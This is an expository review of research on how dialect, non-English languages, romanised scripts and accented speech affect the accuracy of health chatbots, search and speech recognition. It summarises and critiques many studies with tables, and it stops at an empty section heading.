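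Dialect can cause problems at the search step, before the language model writes anything. Tang, Deas and colleagues tested this step in September 2026 in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*. They gave six search systems patients' questions from an online health platform and checked how high each system ranked the doctor's actual response to each question among 112,165 doctors' responses from the same platform.

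For a controlled comparison, the researchers took 4,999 questions in standard English and had programs rewrite each one three times with features of African American English. For natural examples, they used a classifier to pick out 656 questions whose wording resembled the dialect, and kept 647 after removing blank and very short entries such as "zzxczxc". They compared these with 659 questions in standard English from other patients.

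The measure was mean reciprocal rank. If the right response is in place *r* on the list, the question scores 1/*r*, and the system's score is the average over all questions. Suppose the right responses to four questions come 1st, 4th, 5th and 20th:

(1 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) ÷ 4 = 0.375

If dialect pushes only the top response down to 2nd place, the score falls to 0.25. If it pushes only the last response from 20th to 100th, the score falls by just 0.01. The measure therefore depends mostly on the top of the list, which is also the part a chatbot is likely to read.

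One of the six systems, BM25, ranks responses by the words they share with the question. The other five are dense retrievers, which turn each text into a long list of numbers intended to represent its meaning and look for similar lists. In the table, a gap is the score for standard English minus the score for the dialect.

| System | Gap, rewritten questions | Same gap, adjusted for vocabulary | Gap, natural questions | Gain from translating natural questions |
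|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

Every system did worse on the dialect in both sets, although chance could explain BGE-large's gap on the natural questions. A gap of 0.05 is modest, equivalent to one right response in ten slipping from first place to second with nothing else changing.

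### More than vocabulary?

The simplest explanation is that the rewritten questions share fewer words with the doctors' responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues scored every word by how much more often it occurred in one version of the questions than in the other, and added up the scores for each question. They then used regression to estimate the gap that would remain if both versions of a question had the same total. Nearly all of the gap remained (third column).

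They conclude that the gap involves more than surface vocabulary, but BM25's result casts doubt on this. BM25 matches only words, so its whole gap must come from words, yet the adjustment did not shrink that gap. The adjustment evidently misses much of vocabulary's effect. For example, it may not capture the harm done by respelling the one medical term that mattered.

In a further analysis of the dense retrievers, a simple classifier could tell whether a question was in dialect from the list of numbers representing it, with a score of about 99%. In most layers, these numbers contained information about dialect beyond the individual words. The retrievers therefore encode dialect, which Tang and colleagues call a prerequisite for an effect beyond vocabulary but not proof of one, since a retriever can encode information that never affects its ranking.

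### Is machine-made dialect realistic?

The rewriting programs made mistakes that no speaker of the dialect would make. In one case, a patient's "a problem with my gum" became "a problem with for me gum", and "I" became "she", so that somebody else seemed to be ill. Tang and colleagues concede that such errors probably inflate the gap.

Language models have different problems when asked to write the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared real interviews and tweets with ones that three models wrote in the dialect. The table shows how often habitual "be" occurred per 10,000 sentences.

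| | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Tweets | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |

The models also used the feature in different places from the people interviewed, who said things like "everybody be", which none of the models produced. The models filled their invented life stories with absent fathers, gangs and poverty, so a simulated patient might have a stereotyped background as well as unrealistic grammar.

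This is a serious problem for tests in which a model generates the whole patient. *Towards conversational assistants for health applications* (2025), for example, describes prompting ChatGPT to write conversations between a health educator and a heart-failure patient who speaks the dialect. One of the patient's printed lines is "What 'bout coffee and tea?", which hardly differs from anyone's casual English. The problem is smaller when a model only rewords a fixed message and a native speaker checks the result. Dunlap and McCoy's three models are also small and now dated.

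If the dialect in Tang and colleagues' rewritten questions is unrealistic, their results could either overstate or understate the harm. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which dialect features inserted by rule lowered models' accuracy on reasoning questions considerably less than rewrites by people did. Dialect produced by rule may lack whatever makes real dialect hard for a model.

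Their main reply to the objection is that the natural questions also showed the gap, and that it was larger on average. This reply would be stronger if the natural questions were clearly in African American English. A classifier developed for social media selected them, and some of its labels look wrong. It put "bipolar type 2 can be cure?" in the dialect group, though this reads more like second-language English. It put the gum patient's original message, which mentions "front toths", in the standard group. The two groups also asked about different things. Words that set the dialect group apart included "she", "her", "periods" and "baby". If questions about those subjects are harder to match with the right response, a gap would appear even if dialect had no effect.

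Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini translate the 647 natural questions into standard English and ran the searches again, which helps to separate these explanations (see the last column of the gap table). If the wording had caused the gap, translation should have narrowed it. The gap did narrow for BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25, which is good evidence that unusual wording harms search in those systems. Translation made practically no difference for the other three, where the researchers put the effect of natural dialect at no more than about 0.015 in either direction. Most of the gap on natural questions in those three systems probably comes from what the patients asked about, unless the translations lost as much medical detail as they gained in clarity.

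### From search results to advice

Even a large gap in search results would not prove that patients get worse advice, because Tang and colleagues did not have a chatbot answer any of the questions. A chatbot may use several responses, or may be able to answer correctly without them. The 112,165 responses may also include others as useful as the one the doctor wrote, or more useful. One doctor's response to a question about a lump below a girl's rib suggested a third nipple or "a puberty change", and a search system would have lost points for ranking a more careful response higher.

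*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the final advice a user receives. The researchers combined 185 descriptions of symptoms with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care to make 4,440 questions, such as "I have had tremors for a week. Should I go to the doctor?" GPT-5 nano translated them into African American English ("I been having tremors for a week"), and a native speaker checked every distinct phrase. Three models then had to answer each question yes or no.

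OLMo 2, a small open model, answered yes about 8% more often to the dialect versions. For the other two models, the published ranges give only an upper limit on any loss of care, because they cover all the ways Tonneau and colleagues signalled race, including dialect, first names and explicit statements. Across these signals, GPT-5.2's rate of yes answers for Black users was between 0.993 and 1.077 times its rate for white users or, for dialect, its rate for unmarked standard English questions. Dialect therefore lowered GPT-5.2's rate of yes answers by at most 0.7%, and Llama 3.1's by at most 1.7%.

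This is the best evidence so far on medical advice in the dialect, and it doesn't support the fear that chatbots broadly tell its speakers to stay at home. It could still have missed many individual errors, because the questions had no answer key and needless visits could offset missed ones. The messages were also only a sentence or two long and stated the symptom and its duration explicitly, so a chatbot had little chance to misread a habitual "be".

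Older models lost much more accuracy on exam questions. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert 2,850 questions from a general knowledge benchmark and 1,333 logic questions into African American English, following rules for 11 grammatical features. Seven models answered both versions.

| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, dialect | Average fall, seven models |
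|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

Part of the fall may come from converting the questions into dialect. When Zhou and colleagues converted questions back into standard English, 93.7% matched the original in meaning, so a few may no longer have had the same correct answer. Native speakers rated the converter's output 7.97 out of 10 for realism, but they rated ordinary sentences, not exam questions, which few people would phrase in dialect. More usefully for developers, a prompt that combined several strategies, such as telling the model to expect dialect and to answer as an expert teacher, cut GPT-4's gap from 10.7 points to 4.8.

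The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in dialect. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a likely harm, since simpler explanations can leave things out. In health advice, simpler language could also help, because many patients struggle with college-level text.

### Prejudice against the writer

A model can interpret a message correctly and still be biased against the writer because of their dialect, as clinicians sometimes are. The best-known evidence is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death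 more often. Those models are now several generations old, and the experiments tested judgments about people, not medical advice.

A later study by Tonneau and colleagues, with Hofmann as a senior author, compared health, legal and salary advice from three models. In six of the nine combinations of model and task, testing with dialect led to a different conclusion about racial bias than testing with most other signals of race. A hospital that tested a chatbot only with names like "Tyrone" could therefore get a reassuring result that didn't apply to patients who write in dialect.

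The effect of dialect also doesn't depend on the model guessing the writer's race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9.7% of the dialect messages and OLMo 2 for none. Yet dialect changed OLMo 2's advice more than any other model's, evidently because of the wording and not a guess about the writer.

### Nigerian Pidgin and other varieties

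Nearly all of this research concerns one American dialect. There seem to be no comparable clinical tests of Indian, Caribbean or Scottish English, and the one for Nigeria is very small. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) tested two models on 20 cases written in standard English, in Nigerian Pidgin and in English influenced by Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. Nigerian Pidgin has about 120 million speakers, and many linguists consider it a language of its own. The models were the small version of Llama 3.1 and N-ATLAS, an open model built for Nigerian languages and Nigerian-accented English. They classified each case as COVID-19, another pneumonia or no disease.

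| Wording | Llama 3.1, correct | N-ATLAS, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Yoruba-influenced English | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

N-ATLAS, the model built for Nigeria, lost the most accuracy on Pidgin and changed its diagnosis in half of the cases. Gabriel and Yusuf suspect that its training text contained more of the formal Pidgin used by broadcasters such as the BBC than of the Pidgin people speak in clinics. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Llama got three fewer cases right on Pidgin, which could easily be chance. The paper also doesn't report any independent check that the three versions of each case contained the same facts. The result gives a Nigerian clinic reason to test a local model on its own patients' language before relying on it, but the study is too small to show how much accuracy the clinic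 would lose.

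## Other languages and romanised writing

A patient with limited English can often avoid English. The man with chest pain could write to the chatbot in Spanish or Hindi instead of searching for the English word "tight". Whether this helps him depends on how well the chatbot works in his own language.

Researchers can test this with matched pairs of messages, one a translation of the other. Professional translators preserve clinical facts fairly well, so these pairs are more reliable than machine-made imitations of second-language English.

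### The gap in 2023

Early chatbots were clearly worse outside English. In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with XLingEval, their 2023 method for comparing health answers across languages. They translated three collections of health questions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and automatically compared GPT-3.5's answers with experts'.

On one collection of questions, GPT-3.5 contradicted the experts 3 times in English, 5 times in Spanish, 14 times in Chinese and 47 times in Hindi. On questions about medicines, it contradicted them 5 times in English, 23 in Spanish, 48 in Chinese and 51 in Hindi. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the answers also varied more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. MedAlpaca, a medical model, often failed to answer in the patient's language or repeated the same fragments of text.

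### Diagnosis in French and Polish

Two studies from May 2026 used full clinical vignettes. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) used 180 vignettes written in French and translated into English. Two physicians scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning out of 18. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Polish on 30 vignettes drawn from real patients, with scores out of 24. In the table, the English lead is the average score in English minus the average in the other language.

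| Comparison | Model | English lead, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, out of 18 | o3 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.73 |
| | BioMistral | 0.78 | 0.28 to 1.28 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.17 |
| Polish, out of 24 | GPT-5 | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 |
| | Bielik | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 |
| | OpenBioLLM | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 |
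| | Meditron3 | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 |

The best model in each study had practically no gap. For o3, this is partly because the test was too easy, with a median score of 18 out of 18 in both languages. GPT-5 had more room to show a difference, but it was tested on only 30 vignettes, and its interval includes a lead of about two points in either language's favour.

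The other models lost points mostly for their reasoning and choice of tests, and fewer for the final diagnosis. Qwen2.5, for example, got the diagnosis right in 80% of English cases and 75% of Polish ones, though its total score fell by more than a quarter of the scale. In French, only Llama 3.1 did significantly worse on the final diagnosis.

A total score can also hide errors in the decision that matters most to a patient, whether they need to be in hospital. The Polish study gave this decision only one of its 24 points. GPT-5 got it right in 93.1% of English cases and 86.7% of Polish ones, and Qwen2.5 in 93.3% of English cases and 76.7% of Polish ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 30 vignettes are too few to rule out a serious difference between the languages.

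Bielik, a model built for Polish, did no better in Polish than in English. It averaged 11.07 points in Polish, compared with 19.25 for GPT-5, a general-purpose model.

### Health questions in Chinese and Arabic

Shorter factual questions produce smaller gaps between languages. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions in May 2025, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary tract infections. The chatbots answered 95.3% correctly in English (78 wrong out of 1,650) and 93.8% in Chinese (102 wrong out of 1,650).

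The paper's reported language effect of exactly zero applies only to ChatGLM, the reference chatbot in the statistical model, which scored the same in English and Chinese. A separate test across all the chatbots also found no significant difference between the languages (*P* = 0.41). When the researchers told the chatbots to answer as a committee of experts, accuracy was about 91.5% in English and 91.8% in Chinese.

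*Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* (Bashah, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested five free chatbots on 130 questions about medical emergencies in a dental clinic, such as a severe allergic reaction. The questions were ones a dentist would ask, rather than a patient. Over seven days in March 2026, the researchers put every question to each chatbot in three languages and with two prompts, and collected 27,300 answers.

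| Chatbot | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 95.7% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| All five | 93.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

ChatGPT-5.2 did best in Chinese, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did best in English. The differences between languages are less certain than they would be with 27,300 independent answers, because each chatbot answered each question 14 times in each language. ChatGPT-5.2's 58 extra correct answers in Chinese could come from about four questions that it always got right in Chinese and always got wrong in English. Different reviewers graded each language, which could also explain some of the gaps.

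The most up-to-date comparison is *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six flagship models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the summer of 2026. Each model answered 36 questions in English and Chinese about osteonecrosis of the femoral head, a disease in which bone in the hip dies. Every model's median score for clinical accuracy was 5 out of 5 in both languages.

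Specialists found minor safety-related omissions in 8 of the 216 English answers and 16 of the 216 Chinese ones. The net increase came entirely from ChatGPT and Claude, which each went from one omission to five. Chance could explain an increase of that size, and the specialists found no serious safety problem in either language.

None of the models wrote simply enough for patients in either English or Chinese. The median English answer required a US reading level of grade 12 to 19, depending on the model. A patient who switches to Chinese may therefore get an accurate answer that is still too hard to read.

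### Has the gap closed?

For the leading models, the gap between English and French, Polish, Chinese or Arabic on well-written questions is now so small that these tests can barely detect it. The gap was much larger in 2023, when GPT-3.5 contradicted experts several times as often in Chinese as in English.

It's harder to say how much of the change comes from better models. None of the five 2026 studies reused the XLingEval questions, and several of their tests were too easy to reveal much. The best evidence comes from the two vignette studies, in which o3 and GPT-5 had smaller gaps than older models on the same cases.

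The improvement also doesn't extend to every model or language. Several open models still did much worse in Polish, and a hospital may choose an open model because it can download and run it on its own computers, keeping patients' data there. None of the five studies included Hindi, which had the largest gap in 2023. Bazoge and colleagues expect larger gaps in languages with less training text than French.

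All five also used carefully edited questions. A person who writes to a chatbot in their own language may use dialect, make typing errors or, in Hindi, use a different alphabet from the one in the test.

### Real messages in two scripts

Speakers of Indian languages often type them in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects triage, using real messages. The researchers partnered with an Indian maternal-health charity whose WhatsApp service answers questions from pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers, and sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations. Of these, 321 were in English, 1,058 were in the native scripts of five Indian languages and Nepali, and 1,774 were in the same six languages in Latin letters.

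Human annotators labelled each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information. "I am a BP patient", meaning someone with a blood pressure problem, is an example of insufficient information. The definition of an emergency was broad and included any dizziness, bleeding or localised pain. In a check on 200 messages, annotators agreed on 87.5%.

Eight models then labelled the messages, using the same rules and a list of emergency symptoms. The main score was weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of messages given that label that deserved it, with recall, the share of messages deserving the label that got it:

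F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If there are 10 real emergencies and a model flags 12 messages as emergencies, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 67% (8 of 12), its recall is 80% (8 of 10) and its F1 for emergencies is 73%. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, giving more weight to labels with more messages.

The table shows weighted F1 for two of the better models.

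| Language | Messages, native / Latin | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, Latin | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 158 / 702 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Telugu | 140 / 383 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| Kannada | 253 / 210 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 253 / 165 | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Punjabi | 129 / 227 | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Nepali | 125 / 87 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
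| All six | 1,058 / 1,774 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

Every score was lower for text written in Latin letters. Across all the models, the largest gap was 24 points, in Nepali. Even Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, scored nearly 7 points lower overall.

The bottom row understates the problem. GPT-4o's overall gap is 2.6 points, smaller than its gap in any single language. This is because GPT-4o handled Hindi well in both scripts, and Hindi makes up 40% of the messages in Latin letters but only 15% of those in native script, which raises the Latin average.

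Because the two sets of messages also came from different people with different problems, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 HealthBench messages about possible emergencies into all six languages in both scripts. Weighted F1 was still lower for the Latin-script versions, by an average of 5.4 points across five models and by about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is stronger evidence that the script itself causes errors, although machine-made romanised text is probably tidier than a hurried WhatsApp message.

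The paper estimates that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity alone. It multiplies the 41 million people the charity has reached since 2014 by the 56% of messages in Latin letters and by an average performance penalty of 8.6%. The result is not a realistic forecast, because it treats the penalty as an error rate and assumes that a model triages a message from each of those people.

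### Which errors become more common

A lower F1 doesn't mean that more emergencies are dismissed. The next table gives the average results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
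| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised about two-thirds of emergencies in either script. When they missed one in Latin letters, they were more likely to call it unclear, and less likely to call it harmless, than when they missed one in the other script. Most of the fall in F1 came from non-emergencies, which the models often called too vague. One example was a request for general advice about the eighth month of pregnancy.

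The consequences depend on how the service handles unclear messages. If it immediately asks the woman for more detail, it still has a good chance of catching the 19.4% of romanised emergencies that the models labelled "insufficient information". In that case, the romanised messages did better, because the models dismissed only 15.3% of romanised emergencies outright, compared with 21.2% of those in native script. If unclear messages wait in a queue until Monday, the romanised messages have no such advantage.

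The mix of languages affects these figures too. Kannada and Marathi, in which GPT-4o recognised the fewest native-script emergencies, supplied 48% of the native-script messages but only 21% of the romanised ones. GPT-4o's emergency recall was lower for Latin letters than for native script in Hindi, Telugu, Punjabi and Nepali, but higher in Kannada and Marathi. In Punjabi it was 80.0% in native script and 67.2% in Latin letters, so the average across six languages offers little reassurance about romanised Punjabi.

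### Reading the message and acting on it

To find out why the models made mistakes, Khullar and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reasoning captured what the patient had said. It did in 73% of Qwen's errors on the charity's romanised Hindi messages, whereas 81% of the errors in Kannada came from misinterpreting the message.

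The paper gives an example of each problem. In the first, a woman who was seven months pregnant wrote that she couldn't feel her baby move, and the model misinterpreted this as being about a seven-month-old baby. In the second example, a patient had pain and fever three days after bowel surgery. The model interpreted the romanised Hindi correctly and identified the symptoms as warning signs, but classified the urgency as dependent on further details. The correct answer was to seek emergency care.

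Converting romanised messages into native script recovers most of the lost performance. When GPT-4o converted the charity's romanised messages, its own F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating the messages into English helped slightly less, with scores of 78.9 and 77.1. The same messages were scored before and after each change, so a different mix of languages can't explain the gains.

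However, translating native-script messages into English worsened the results by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 points for Qwen3-80B. Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues suggest that translation might help models that are much stronger in English than in Polish. Given the Indian results, a service should test whether translation helps its chatbot before adding it.

### Selective routing

Khullar and colleagues used these findings to design a method called uncertainty-based selective routing:

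1. The model labels the original message with the usual prompt.
2. If the label is "emergency" or "non-emergency", the system accepts it.
3. If the label is "insufficient information", the model tries again. This time it first rewrites the message in clean native script, then reasons step by step and chooses a final label.

They compared this with rewriting every message. The table covers only the messages in Latin letters.

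| Method | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, emergency recall | Qwen3-80B, F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Rewriting every message | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Selective routing | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Rewriting every message raised GPT-4o's F1 but made it miss far more emergencies. Selective routing avoids this because it keeps every emergency label the model has already given, so emergency recall cannot fall.

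It also can't catch an emergency that the model has labelled "non-emergency", because the system accepts that label too. The researchers designed the method after studying errors on these messages, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

The method needs fairly little computation, since only 24% of GPT-4o's messages and 16% of Qwen3-80B's needed a second attempt. The paper reports that it cuts the amount of text the models produce by 76% and 85%, but those are the shares of messages that skipped the second attempt. The actual reductions, based on the paper's own counts, are 24% and 52%.

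### When language suggests a location

A model that understands every language equally well may still give different advice in each, because it infers where the patient lives. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and a single invented patient, a 38-year-old who had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull.

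Wong wrote the message in six languages and sent each version 30 times. He then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended an emergency department.

| Language | No location | US location |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
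| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Poor comprehension doesn't explain the results in the first column. The model rated the case about equally severe in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. When it translated the Japanese message into English and then triaged the translation, it recommended an emergency department in 36.7% of runs. The patient's location also affected the rate when the message was in English. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered it from 30% to 6.7%, and placing them in Mumbai lowered it to zero.

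Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. This explanation fits the direction of most of the changes but not their size. If the added sentence had only corrected a wrong guess about location, the rates for the other languages should have been near the English rate of 40%, but Chinese reached 96.7% and Hindi 73.3%. Perhaps the model treats a Hindi speaker in the United States differently from an English speaker there, or perhaps an explicit location carries more weight in a message that isn't in English. The results are consistent with both explanations.

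It also can't show which advice was right, because no doctor set a correct answer. Thirty runs of one message measure how consistently one model responds to one case, so the percentages may be very different for chest pain or for another model.

The result is still a serious problem for comparisons between languages. A researcher who sent this case in English and Hindi without a location would find 30% and 0%, and might conclude that the model puts Hindi speakers at risk. With a US location in both messages, the figures would be 40% and 73.3%, which suggests the opposite. The comparison without a location shows what happens to patients who don't mention where they are, while the one with a location comes closer to the effect of language alone.

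A sound test would therefore state the same location in both versions and use an answer key written for that location. Of the studies above, the Polish one is most exposed to this problem, because the need for a hospital bed can depend on local practice. The comparison of scripts is less exposed, since Hindi suggests the same country in either alphabet.

Without a patient's location, a chatbot could give a Hindi speaker in San Francisco advice meant for Mumbai. A simple remedy is for the developer to give the model the location, or for the chatbot to ask for it before giving advice.

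### Bilingual people playing patients

All of these tests used messages written in advance. A chatbot that takes a medical history also has to ask sensible questions and use the answers. *Multilingual Evaluation of a Large Language Model-Based Primary Care Chatbot* (2026) tested this with 31 bilingual people, of whom 11 spoke Mandarin, 10 Spanish and 10 Hindi. They role-played patients in five invented cases, once in English and once in their other language.

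PCP-Bot (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, *PCP-Bot*, 2026) is a chatbot that uses GPT-4o to ask patients about their concerns before an appointment. Patients talk to it instead of typing. It then writes a summary of about 200 words for the doctor, always in English.

| Language | Ease of use, compared with English | Quality of conversation | Quality of summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
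| Mandarin | No significant difference | Worse | No deficit reported |
| Spanish | No deficit reported | Worse | Worse |

Trust in the chatbot and the effort of using it were similar in all the languages. Participants generally found it natural and accurate but also reported repetition, transcription errors and missed follow-up questions. Usability problems were more frequent in languages other than English.

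Hindi did best and Spanish worst, which is surprising because the reverse was true of GPT-3.5 in 2023. With only 10 or 11 people per language, one or two harsh judges could change the ranking, and there could be a real difference for Hindi even though the study found no significant one. Everyone also did each case in English first, so by the second conversation they had practised the story and may have been bored with it, either of which could have changed their ratings.

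The participants could also check the English summary for missing symptoms, which a patient who speaks only Spanish could not do.

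## Accented speech

The man with chest pain may prefer speaking to a chatbot over typing, which is hard with a painful arm. Voice chatbots have two main designs, and his accent can affect the advice differently in each.

In a transcribe-then-answer system, the language model receives only a transcript, so the speaker's accent can't bias it directly, although dialect grammar may. Accent causes errors earlier, when speech recognition software converts the speech to text. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI note-taking, explains that accented speech may fit more than one sequence of words. The software chooses between them based partly on the sound and partly on which words usually occur together in its training data. It can therefore mistake a rare drug name spoken in an unfamiliar accent for a common word that sounds similar.

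An accent can also make short words hard to tell apart. Many Americans distinguish "can" from "can't" as much by the weak vowel in "can" as by the final "t". A speaker who gives both words a full vowel and drops the "t" removes both cues.

An audio language model receives the sound itself, so it can use a cough or a breathless voice, which a transcript usually leaves out. It also often replies sooner. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026), which introduces a medical audio model, reports longer delays for systems that transcribe speech before answering. But an audio model can misrecognise words, or recognise every word and still give different advice because of how the speaker sounds.

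### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with one that a person has checked, and count the words that the software substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*). The word error rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of words spoken.

Word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

The word error rate can exceed 100%, because software can insert any number of words that nobody said. The rate also counts every word equally.

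| Patient's words | Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't feel my left arm" | "I can feel my left arm" | 1 in 6 words | 17% |
| "Um, I, uh, I can't, you know, feel my left arm" | "I can't feel my left arm" | 5 in 11 words | 45% |

The first transcript reverses a symptom that may indicate a stroke, while the second has a much higher error rate but keeps all the medically important information.

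*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate tracks clinical harm, using 298 patient utterances that speech recognition had got wrong. Some came from mock consultations and others from real calls in which an AI agent checked on patients after cataract surgery. Two clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most errors would not have, and word error rate was a poor guide to which ones would.

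Some researchers also calculate an error rate for medical terms alone. This gives proper weight to a wrong drug name, but it would miss the lost "can't", which isn't a medical term.

### Gaps in speech recognition

In the best-known early study, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognition systems. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (cited in Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, *TRIDENT*, 2025). The gap came from how the systems interpreted sounds rather than how they predicted word sequences, which suggests that pronunciation mattered more than dialect grammar.

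*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in recordings of nurses visiting patients at home in New York. Amazon's general system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, and the rates for its medical system were 54% and 37%. OpenAI's Whisper had higher error rates for both groups (75% and 72%), and chance could explain the difference between them. The study recruited 35 Black and white patients, but the 860 utterances it analysed came from ten of them, five in each group, so one or two patients who were hard to transcribe could account for much of the gap.

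Short answers make triage conversations difficult to transcribe. In the same recordings, Amazon's general system had an average error rate of 37% for utterances of more than 11 words, but 86% for those under five words. It often recognised a short answer correctly but attributed it to the wrong speaker. If a nurse asks "Any chest pain?" and the patient's "yes" is attributed to the nurse, the transcript contains no answer from the patient.

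#### Nigerian, British and American consultations

Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, ran six speech recognition systems on 191 simulated consultations from three countries.

| Recordings | Consultations | Word error rate | Error rate on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 25 | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| United States | 109 | 8.7% | 4.5% |

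The error rate was about twice as high for the Nigerian recordings as for the American ones overall, and about five times as high for medical terms. Typical errors across the study included transcribing "hypertension" as "high tension", and "Dioralyte", which treats dehydration, as "diuretics", which make the body lose water.

Accent may not explain the whole gap. The three sets had different scripts, illnesses and recording conditions, and only 11 people, all medical professionals, voiced the Nigerian set. A better controlled comparison would have Nigerian and American speakers read the same consultations into the same microphone.

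#### Indian English and drug names

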